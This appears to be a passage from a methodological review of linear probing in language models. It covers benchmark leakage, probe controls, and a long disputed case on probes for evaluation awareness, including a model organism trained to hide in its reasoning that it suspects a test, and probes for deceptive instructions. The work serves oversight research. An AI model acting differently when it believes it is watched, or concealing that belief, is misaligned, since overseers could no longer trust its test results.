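Existing benchmarks are convenient held-out tests, but superficial features sometimes predict their labels. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited 14 benchmarks with a logistic regression on six features of the text: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, hedging, length in words, average word length and variety of words. For question-and-answer benchmarks, the classifier used only the answers.

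On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, the probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the two negation features lowered this to 0.592. Negation is partly legitimate evidence here, since "No, that's a myth" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. It is still a problem for a truth probe, which could score well by detecting "no" and "not".

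The worst case was HaluEval QA, with an AUROC of 0.973. Its false answers, written by a language model, average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct ones. The HaluBench benchmark reuses 10,000 of these examples, so testing on both would not give two independent checks. Some benchmarks were nearly clean, including PIQA, a test of physical common sense, with an AUROC of 0.509.

A cue can also correlate with truth in one benchmark and with falsehood in another. Longer answers tend to be true in TruthfulQA and false in HaluEval QA. A probe that had partly learned length from TruthfulQA would do badly on HaluEval QA even if it had also found a real truth direction.

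Namjoo and colleagues then made a cleaned version of TruthfulQA. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the question whose answers most reinforce the surface cues and refits the classifier, then puts back any question that doesn't bring the leakage back. It kept 476 of the 790 questions, and on those the six features had an AUROC of 0.528.

To see whether the cues affect probes, they fitted logistic regressions to fixed text representations from nine models, once on all of TruthfulQA and once on the cleaned set. They tested each probe on 131 pairs of answers with the usual cues reversed and on 131 pairs written without regard to the cues. The table shows how often the probes chose the true answer, where guessing would score 0.5.

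| Representation | Reversed cues, full training set | Reversed cues, cleaned set | Ordinary pairs, full training set | Ordinary pairs, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Six surface features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |

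With the full training set, the probes for five of the nine models scored below chance on the reversed pairs. Cleaning reduced this to two. The probes that gained most from cleaning showed no such improvement when trained on random subsets of 476 questions, so the smaller training set doesn't explain their gains. Llama's probe remained below chance after cleaning, which suggests it relied on related cues that the six features don't capture.

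The ordinary pairs can't show that the probes detect truth, even though they look like the fairer test. Most of the probes scored above 0.6 on them, but the six features alone scored 0.679 after cleaning, at least as high as any of the nine probes with the same training data. The features may score this well because a language model wrote the pairs, and its true and false answers may differ in style even when it isn't told to make them differ. Most of the nine models are small, so larger ones might do better.

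### What a direction without the concept would score

The choice of control can change the conclusion completely. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed a language model for ten emotions and reported several controls on the same test set:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token vectors before the first layer | 54.5% |
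| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe beats the shuffled-label control by 53 percentage points but beats a word-count baseline by only 9. That baseline achieves most of the probe's accuracy without using the language model or word order.

**Shuffled labels** test whether a result could be luck. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) repeated the training with 200 random shufflings of the labels. From layer 16 onwards, the real probe beat all 200 probes trained on shuffled labels, which would happen by chance about one time in 200. As with the ambition probes, this test can't detect leakage, and a probe that relies entirely on vocabulary would also pass.

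**Control tasks** test whether the probe could have memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them when researchers often used small neural networks as probes. The real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the control task, each word received a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The probe could solve this only by learning the tag of each word separately. Hewitt and Liang defined

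selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was weak evidence about ELMo, although this doesn't prove that it had memorised the parts of speech.

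Selectivity can also affect comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

A probe can't learn the random tag of a word that is missing from its training data, so holding out words prevents this kind of memorisation, whereas a control task only measures how much a probe could memorise. For a concept that changes within a text, *Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts the control task by exchanging whole sequences of labels between texts. On a parity task (whether a count is odd or even), its control probes stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline, while the real probes were almost perfect.

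**Surface baselines** need as much care as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for unsafe prompts with classifiers trained on the same splits. The classifiers used single words, adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or prompt length alone. The study reported the best classifier, which used character sequences.

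The strongest baseline is sometimes hard to predict. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, sentence embeddings (vectors designed to capture a sentence's meaning) identified the difficulty level of 62% of questions, the word-frequency classifier 73%, and the probe 90%. With embeddings as the only baseline, the probe's lead would have been 28 percentage points instead of 17.

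*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its probes to beat word counts by at least 10 percentage points on some of its data. The emotion probe would have narrowly missed that threshold. But a large margin doesn't prove that a direction contains the concept, since a probe may detect nuisance features that are too complex for word counts to capture.

If the concept is something about the model itself, such as what it will do next, a probe on another model can serve as the baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used a probe to predict whether a 70-billion-parameter model's reply would "derail", with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had not produced the replies, reached 0.72, because the prompts that led to derailment were also more ambiguous. The difference between the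 two scores may reflect something specific to the larger model, or just that it represents the prompts better. This baseline would be misleading for a concept such as sentiment, because a small model can represent the sentiment of a text too.

Probing an **untrained network** shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input. Random weights mix up the input but don't necessarily erase it, so a probe may still be able to read it. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe on a molecule-generating network scored 0.586 at predicting a molecule's suitability as a drug. The same probe scored 0.581 on an untrained copy, so training had contributed almost nothing to how readable the property was.

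Language models give mixed results. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three of them for features that identify groups of tokens. Average scores were 0.76–0.84 after training and 0.60–0.68 with random weights. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an untrained Pythia-70M showed about three fifths of the trained model's average effect for memorised text. But in *Inside the Loop* (2026), where small networks had to follow a chain of several steps, probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance. We would expect this pattern if random weights can pass on information already in the input but rarely compute anything useful from it.

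A good probe score on an untrained network undermines the claim that the model learned to represent the concept, though it doesn't refute the claim that the concept is readable.

### Four hundred items from five templates

A score can also exceed a baseline because the test contains too little independent evidence. Items from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they contribute less information than the same number of unrelated items. If a test has n items, with m from each template, and the probe's results on two items from the same template have correlation r, then

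effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

For 400 items from 5 templates, m is 80 items per template. If items from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 79 × 0.1 = 8.9, so the test gives about as much information as 45 independent items. If the probe is 80% accurate, the usual 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, whereas treating the items as independent would give about 4.

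More items from the same templates hardly help. With 5 templates and this correlation, the effective number of items can't exceed 50, however many the templates produce. If the 400 items came from 50 templates instead, the effective number would be about 235. Researchers also have to estimate the correlation, and five templates are too few to do that well. The same calculation applies to natural text, with users, forums or documents in place of templates.

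Jayabahu's results show that a narrow interval can be misleading. In a run with 300 games, the probe for deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.965, with an interval from 0.948 to 0.978. Larger runs with 1,000 and 2,000 games gave 0.849 and 0.897, both below that interval. Jayabahu calculated the interval by resampling the test games while keeping the probe and the split fixed, so it did not include the variation from fitting a new probe to new data.

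### When a held-out test fails

One failed probe is much weaker evidence than one successful probe, because showing that no direction works would require excluding every possible direction. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* provides an example. The researchers gave networks with random weights a list of nine numbered sentences. At layer 6 they added a random vector to the activations of one sentence, and at layer 24 they trained a linear probe to identify that sentence from the activation just after the list. The probes failed when the sentences weren't numbered.

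The fixed probes did clearly better than guessing on sentences that were not in the training data, but not when the researchers removed the numbering from those same sentences. The test on new sentences did not reveal the probes' dependence on numbering, because every list had numbers.

The information may still have been present when the probe failed. The probe may have partly relied on the number labels, but removing them also shortened the text and moved every sentence closer to the position where the probe read the activation. The paper doesn't separate these explanations. Fitting a new probe to unnumbered lists would be a useful next step. If it succeeded, the information would still be there along a different direction, but a failure would leave open that it was in another layer, at another token or in a nonlinear form.

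Directions fitted to games that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 on games where the model had to work the bit out. Jayabahu then fitted new probes to the second kind of game, and these reached 1.000 by layer 24. Refitting can also create a failure that a fixed direction avoids. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 alternative wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted to the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs on rival trials between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single fixed direction stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting scores for both refitted probes and a fixed direction, because a change in a refitted probe's score may come from the model or from the new fit.

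For one of these wordings, the refitted probe and the fixed direction both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed direction scored 0.986. A perfect score on a test from the same source as the training data therefore doesn't rule out other directions that would score just as well on that test but quite differently on other data.

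A successful held-out test doesn't show that the model uses the direction. In the Gemma model that deceived every rival, the direction read the true bit perfectly, but adding it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, reported in an Alignment Forum post that ordinary probes for gender missed the direction that GPT-J used.

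## A disputed case: does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave better during tests than in ordinary use, which would make its test results misleading. Several groups have looked for evaluation awareness using directions fitted to constructed prompts, and many of those directions scored well on held-out data. But researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size and whether the directions capture it at all.

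### The usual recipe

Researchers write some prompts that announce a test and others that read as ordinary use, and take the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets as a direction. They then check how well this direction separates tests from ordinary use in another set of labelled prompts.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this recipe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They derived the direction from 203 short constructed examples, such as the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" with "Yes" and "No" as possible answers. They then scored the direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The prompts labelled as ordinary use are real users' requests, such as one for a lecture on a project-planning method, while those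 labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions.

Each model gets a single number:

score = the largest value, over all layers, of |AUROC − 0.5|

AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both give a score of 0.2. The recipe therefore doesn't fix the layer or the sign of the direction until after the test, which inflates the scores.

Chaudhary and colleagues found that the score increased with model size, roughly following a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, and suggested that these models had seen evaluation data during training.

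Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same examples and test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it went up and down as model size increased. The best layer tended to be late in small models and early in large ones. Manek took this as a sign that scale changes where a model represents evaluation awareness.

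Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The probe for Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC (0.873), but only 51% of the model's usable answers were correct. The model may have had information that it couldn't use in its answers, or the probe may have detected something else.

### Thirty-six wordings of the same contrast

The recipe doesn't specify how a prompt should announce a test. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, then paired each announcement with each description to make 36 pairs. The task text was the same in every pair, so the directions could differ only because of the wording around it.

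Each pair of prompts gave a stable direction, and a single task was enough to recover it almost exactly (0.99). But directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, 40% depended on how the prompt announced the test, and 32% depended on how the other prompt described ordinary use. The common part could be the concept, or it could be vocabulary that all the announcements share.

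The main results cover four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows their scores for three of the pairs. All three use the same announcement, which describes a trial under live human supervision, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
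|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first description would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, while one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

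Four models are too few for a reliable correlation. In the last row, for example, the three larger models are practically tied, and the trend comes entirely from the smallest. Noël therefore checked whether the trends were noise from the test prompts by splitting the prompts into halves and calculating each wording's trend on both. The trends in the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. This shows that the trends are mostly reproducible on new test prompts, but not that they would hold for other models, since both halves used the same four.

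Noël also says that wording explains why the two published studies found opposite trends. This is doubtful because Chaudhary and colleagues took their directions from the same 203 examples as Manek. The studies tested different models and may have formatted the prompts differently. Formatting can affect the results, since Chaudhary and colleagues found that one OpenAI model scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

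The published examples are also more varied than any one of Noël's wordings. A direction Noël took from a single published example had a similarity of 0.14 to the direction from the full set, while directions from two halves of the set had a similarity of 0.93 to each other. The published direction averages over many phrasings, although every example has the same question-and-answer form, so the results for single wordings may exaggerate how fragile the published direction is.

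### Why more wordings help and more test prompts don't

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how much the scores depend on the model. A student's mark on an essay depends on the student, the question and the examiner, and the theory estimates how much each contributes. In Noël's analysis, the model takes the place of the student, and it accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

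Much of the rest came from wordings that rank the models differently. A wording that raised every model's score by the same amount would do no harm to a comparison, but one that favours small models does. The reliability of a ranking is

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(k·n))

M is the variance between models. W is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I is the corresponding variance for test prompts, and R is the remaining variance. The ranking averages over k wordings and n blocks of test prompts. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only differences between the models, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80.

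If we set M to 1, Noël's estimates imply that W is about 46, I about 3.4 and R about 32. With one wording and the four blocks of test prompts that Noël used, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 46 + 0.85 + 8) ≈ 0.018

Doubling the number of test prompts raises the reliability only to 0.019, because the 46 does not change. Doubling the number of wordings halves the 46 and raises the reliability to 0.035. With unlimited test prompts and one wording, the reliability would reach 0.021. With unlimited wordings and the same four blocks, it would reach 0.54, and the test prompts would then be the limiting factor.

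Noël recommends about nine wordings, assuming that the models really differ as much as their published scores do. The published scores span 0.102 across the four models, but Noël's scores span only 0.023 when averaged over all the wordings.

Low reliability can also mean that the models are alike. If four people are nearly the same height, most of the variation in their measured heights comes from measurement error, even with a decent tape measure. So the 0.8% is a good reason not to rank these four models by their scores, but it doesn't show that the directions are meaningless.

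Small decisions in the software also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, changing how a file stored its line breaks reversed the sign of one of the main results.

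### Test prompts that word counts can sort

A classifier using only word counts separated the two classes of test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "me" indicated a user's request. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. The word-count classifier was trained on labelled examples from this set and the directions were not, so Noël doesn't claim that the classifier beats them. But the result means that nearly any direction related to layout or source could score well here.

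Noël tested how well a direction without the concept would score by taking Manek's published examples and randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This removes the consistent contrast between test and ordinary use but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Across four Qwen models and two prompt formats, these scrambled directions scored 70–116% as high as the published ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published direction scored 0.190, while the scrambled directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. No model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the scrambled average in both formats.

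Scrambled directions do so well because multiple-choice questions and chat messages differ in many ways. Their activations are therefore far apart along many directions, and an arbitrary direction will usually capture part of the gap. Taking the best layer and ignoring the sign, as the recipe does, raises the scores further.

The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël repeated the check with a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions, and word counts also separated those, with an AUROC of 0.993. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 model-concept combinations were clearly above their scrambled controls.

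### What survived the reanalysis

The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could apply. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from choosing the best layer, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. The scrambled-direction control would be a stricter test, but it has not been applied because it requires running all 15 models again. Noël also found two published score files in which the layers and test prompts appear to be swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is right.

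Manek's claim about layers did not hold up when Noël resampled the test prompts. The best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and across 83% in the worst case. Many layers have nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest.

Noël's 0.8% figure comes from four fairly small models in one family, and Noël wrote all 36 wordings, which may vary more or less than other researchers' wordings would. In two later replications, the choice of model accounted for more of the variance, 3.2% across six Qwen3 models and 13.1% across four OLMo-2 models. Wordings still produced trends in both directions, but 67% of the trends were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. A single wording would therefore mislead less often in those families than in Qwen 2.5.

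### Separating the format from the purpose

Noël's word counts can't show which feature of the test prompts a direction follows. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova tested one candidate, the layout of benchmark questions, by collecting all four combinations of layout and purpose:

| | Purpose: test | Purpose: ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from three benchmarks | Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
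| Free-form text | Opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning dataset | Users' requests from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chats |

A language model rewrote each request, with instructions to keep the content and not to mention a test. The benchmark questions were originally more than twice as long as the users' requests (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova selected requests to match the distribution of lengths.

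She then trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests. She trained the other on all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Users' requests | Rewritten requests |
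|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by layout in every case where layout and purpose disagreed. Other layers gave nearly the same result. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had practically no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formal language. The result also didn't depend on answers that the rewriting model had sometimes filled in by mistake, since removing them raised the share of rewritten multiple-choice prompts classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

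The second row is less convincing than it looks. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn a prompt's purpose once layout no longer predicts it, but the prompt's source still predicts it perfectly. Both groups labelled as ordinary use come from ShareGPT and the other two don't, so the probe could have learned what ShareGPT users talk about. The prompts used to evaluate the probe also came from the same four groups as its training prompts. The dialogue lines are a weak stand-in for a test, since an opening line on its own doesn't ask the model to solve anything.

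Neither probe flagged any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. Those prompts look like ordinary, if harmful, requests, so the model may not represent them as tests. But a probe that detects a prompt's purpose should have flagged some of them, because they are tests.

### Sixteen matched pairs and real chats

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 matched pairs from an earlier study to find a direction. Each pair gives the same task twice, once after "You are talking to a real user" and once after "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The pairs don't contain benchmark layout, so a probe can't learn it from them. They tested the direction on prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and on real conversations from WildChat.

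The experiment covered six models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7, averaged over ten samples of the test prompts. This is the best evidence for a general direction, because the training pairs and the test prompts have little in common. If the direction had captured only the phrase "AI evaluator", there would be no obvious reason for it to respond to MASK.

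The two kinds of test prompt still differ in more than their purpose. In a typical MASK prompt, the model plays a role, such as a shop manager whose boss wants him to hide the real reason for closing. Most WildChat messages don't involve a role like this. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the training pairs keep these features constant, so the direction shouldn't depend on them much. However, as the example with correlated noise showed, keeping a feature constant during training doesn't guarantee that it won't affect the direction's readings later. Their direction is a difference of means, which is less prone to this problem. But all 16 pairs make the same kind of contrast, and Noël's results suggest that a different kind could give a rather different direction.

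Heidari and colleagues also tried random directions, whose AUROCs averaged about 0.5 with a small spread. The small spread is better evidence than the average that random directions separate the sets poorly. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so random directions would average 0.5 even if each separated the sets well. A harder control would use 16 pairs with an irrelevant contrast, such as "You are talking to a nurse" and "You are talking to a plumber".

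Some of the detailed results don't fit a general direction. In the Olmo models, several layers scored below chance. In Nemotron, the largest model, the last-token probe worked only in the first few layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated the sets, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. The threshold they had chosen using two other benchmarks (school mathematics and common misconceptions) then put MASK on the wrong side, so which end of the direction corresponded to "test" depended on the benchmark.

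The direction also failed to predict when a model would mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had another language model rate them for signs of evaluation awareness. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the best correlation was below that of random directions. This is weak evidence against the direction, because the rater found no such signs in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

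### A model that marks the tests it recognises

All of these studies label a prompt by where it came from. But a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or suspect that a real user is testing it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label what the model itself had recognised. A model organism is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study.

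They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning while still adding the symbol.

The model's use of the symbol depends strongly on what it reads about its situation. The model marked 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench when the system prompt identified it as one of the fictional models. Adding a statement that the conversation was an evaluation raised this to 94.3%. A statement that it was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset tested. Without either statement, the model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 14.8% of its answers to WildChat.

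Donnelly and colleagues then fitted ten linear probes to the original Qwen model, which had not learned the symbol, and tested whether the probes could predict it. Four probes came from constructed contrasts, including one from the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The other six came from the original model's own reasoning, labeled by whether it mentioned being tested. The table compares the 16-pair probe with the best of these six. Both are differences of means and use activations from just before the model starts to reason.

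| Test prompts | 16 matched pairs | The model's own remarks |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers (requests with hints of a test) | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

Each of these AUROCs compares prompts within one dataset, so a probe can't score well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The 16-pair direction did no better than chance on three of the four sets, and all four constructed directions were below chance on WildChat. The constructed directions had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

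The high scores on BIG-Bench Hard mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The 16-pair direction had an AUROC of only 0.427 on the same prompts at the start of the reasoning.

Without that set, the advantage of training on the model's own remarks comes entirely from WildChat. The result is still notable because WildChat contains real conversations, and the probe separates those the model treats as tests from the rest. But training on the model's remarks doesn't reliably help, since the weakest of the six probes had a median of 0.477.

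A direction that fails as a detector may still influence the model. Adding the 16-pair direction to the activations raised the rate of marked answers from 5.0% to 40.8% on HarmBench and from 14.8% to 37.5% on WildChat.

The symbol is an imperfect label too. It correlates mainly with the original model's remarks about signs of a test question (0.42), and its correlation with remarks about a user's intention to test the model is slightly negative. The training may have encouraged this, because Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark answers only if they had the symbol and WildChat answers only if they lacked it. The model could have learned to mark certain kinds of question as well as tests it recognises. Only one such model exists so far, and its training may have shifted its activations away from those on which the researchers fitted the probes.

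### What would settle it

Part of the dispute is whether layout should count as a nuisance feature. People often recognise an exam by its layout, and a language model might do the same, so a direction for evaluation awareness could legitimately respond to layout. But it should also respond when somebody announces a test in plain prose, and it should respond less when a user pastes in a multiple-choice question and asks for help with it. The prompts used to test the direction therefore need to include many such cases, from more than one source.

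The most useful experiment would combine the methods of Noël and of Donnelly and colleagues. Researchers could fit directions to many wordings, average them to keep what the wordings share, and test whether the average predicts the symbol within a single source and layout. They would need to compare this average with averages of the same number of directions fitted to irrelevant contrasts. If the average clearly beat those controls in several model organisms with different training, the result would be hard to explain as an effect of wording, layout or source.

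If it failed, researchers could fit a new probe to the symbol itself and test it on sources left out of the fitting. Success would show that something predictive of the symbol is linearly readable and that the constructed announcements had given the wrong direction. Even then, the probe might be detecting the model's plan to write "§" rather than its belief that it is being tested. To tell these apart, researchers could train a second model to mark tests differently, for example by ending its answer with a set phrase. They could then check whether directions fitted to the first model's examples also predict the second model's behaviour.

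## Transfer between constructed and natural text

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of data is to fit a probe to one kind and apply it, without refitting, to the other. Merzouk and colleagues did this in both directions for the length of a model's answers, and Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, did it for emotions. In both studies, the training set that transferred worse had offered the probe an easy shortcut. The studies seem to conflict on which kind of data is better, since more natural text gave the better probes for answer length, while texts that a psychologist wrote for the experiment gave the better probes for emotions.

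### Predicting how much of an answer is left

Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, at each token of a model's answer, how many tokens remained. The labels come from counting tokens, so labelling mistakes can't explain the results.

Two of the seven datasets are the synthetic counting tasks, in which the model counts up from 0 to n or down from n to 0, for n from 0 to 300. The other five contain school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions, long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts) and trivia. The paper calls these five "natural-language" datasets, although they are mostly benchmark questions and the models wrote the answers. The comparison is therefore between varied text and very rigid text, neither of which people wrote for their own purposes.

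The baseline always predicts the median remaining length in the test data. It is hard to beat because it uses information about the test answers that a transferred probe doesn't have. The table counts the cases across Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B in which a probe's average error was lower than the baseline's.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Cases that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language tasks | Other natural-language tasks | 19 of 26 |
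| Natural-language tasks | Counting | 10 of 18 |
| Counting | Counting the other way | 2 of 6 |
| Counting | Natural-language tasks | 0 of 22 |

Merzouk and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to regularization, meaning anything that restricts the solutions a fitting method can reach. In the counting data, a single feature of the prompt, the number n, determines the length of the answer. A probe can use any direction that correlates with n, even if that direction has nothing to do with length in other texts. Natural-language tasks have no single feature like this, so the probe has to find a direction that works for many kinds of prompt, and that direction also works to some extent on the counting data. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results well.

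The probes fitted to counting down are the clearest example of failed transfer. In Llama and Olmo, they were wrong by fewer than 5 tokens on new examples of counting down. When the models counted up, the errors were 184 and 169 tokens, compared with about 117 for a constant guess. The probes had probably learned to read the last number written, which shows how far the model still has to go when it counts down, but how far it has come when it counts up. Each number takes up about two tokens, so a probe that read only the last number would be wrong by about 200 tokens on average when the model counted up.

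The counting datasets are also smaller, with 301 training examples each, compared with 800 to 10,000 for the others. Merzouk and colleagues didn't compare datasets of equal size, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Probes fitted to OpenThoughts beat the baseline in 5 of 6 tests on counting, although it has only 800 training questions, of which 500 remained for Llama after the researchers removed unfinished answers. Probes fitted to GSM8K, which has nearly 7,500 questions, beat the baseline in only 2 of 6. GSM8K is also more uniform, since all its questions are school mathematics problems.

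The difference between 10 of 18 and 0 of 22 overstates how well natural-language training worked. In the 10 successful cases, the error was only 2–15% lower than that of a constant guess, while probes fitted to the counting task itself had an error at least 64% lower. The 22 failures also come from only six combinations of model and counting task, each tested on several datasets, so they are far from independent.

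### From a count to a concept

Unlike a concept direction, a probe that predicts a number can fail because its predictions are all too high or too low. Suppose a probe predicts 310, 300 and 290 remaining tokens where the true values are 60, 50 and 40. The order and spacing are right, but a constant guess of 50 would be much more accurate. AUROC, the measure that most studies of concepts use, ignores such an offset. Merzouk and colleagues didn't rescale the transferred predictions or report how well they ranked the positions, so some of the 22 failures might look better by AUROC.

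The counting experiment is good evidence against constructed data in which one feature gives away the label. This part of the result should extend to concepts, and Marks and Tegmark tried to avoid the problem by matching the frequencies of country names in true and false statements. The experiment provides little evidence about constructed data that varies such features. Merzouk and colleagues could have tested this by writing 50 synthetic tasks with different relations between the prompt and the length of the answer.

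### Emotion with and without emotion words

Keeman's experiment compares two sets of texts about eight emotions, including grief, rage and terror. The first has 80 crowdsourced texts with explicit emotion words such as "devastated" or "furious". The second has 96 short vignettes that convey the emotion only through events and behaviour. One vignette about grief describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a photograph and a small urn across from the other seat.

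Keeman fitted probes to classify the emotion of texts, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives each probe's AUROC on the set of texts it was not fitted to. The "loss" columns show how much lower this is than the AUROC of a probe fitted to the same kind of text as the test set.

| Model | Emotion words → vignettes | Loss | Vignettes → emotion words | Loss |
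|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.809 | 0.124 | 0.924 | 0.075 |
| Llama 1B, base | 0.852 | 0.102 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.056 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Llama 8B, base | 0.927 | 0.061 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.921 | 0.066 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 0.943 | 0.046 | 0.958 | 0.042 |

Probes fitted to the vignettes transferred better in every model, by about 11 percentage points in the 1B models and 1.5 to 3.5 points in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that probes fitted to texts with emotion words partly learn the words, while the vignettes give a purer emotion signal. Keeman also concludes that larger models represent an emotion more consistently across the different ways a text can convey it.

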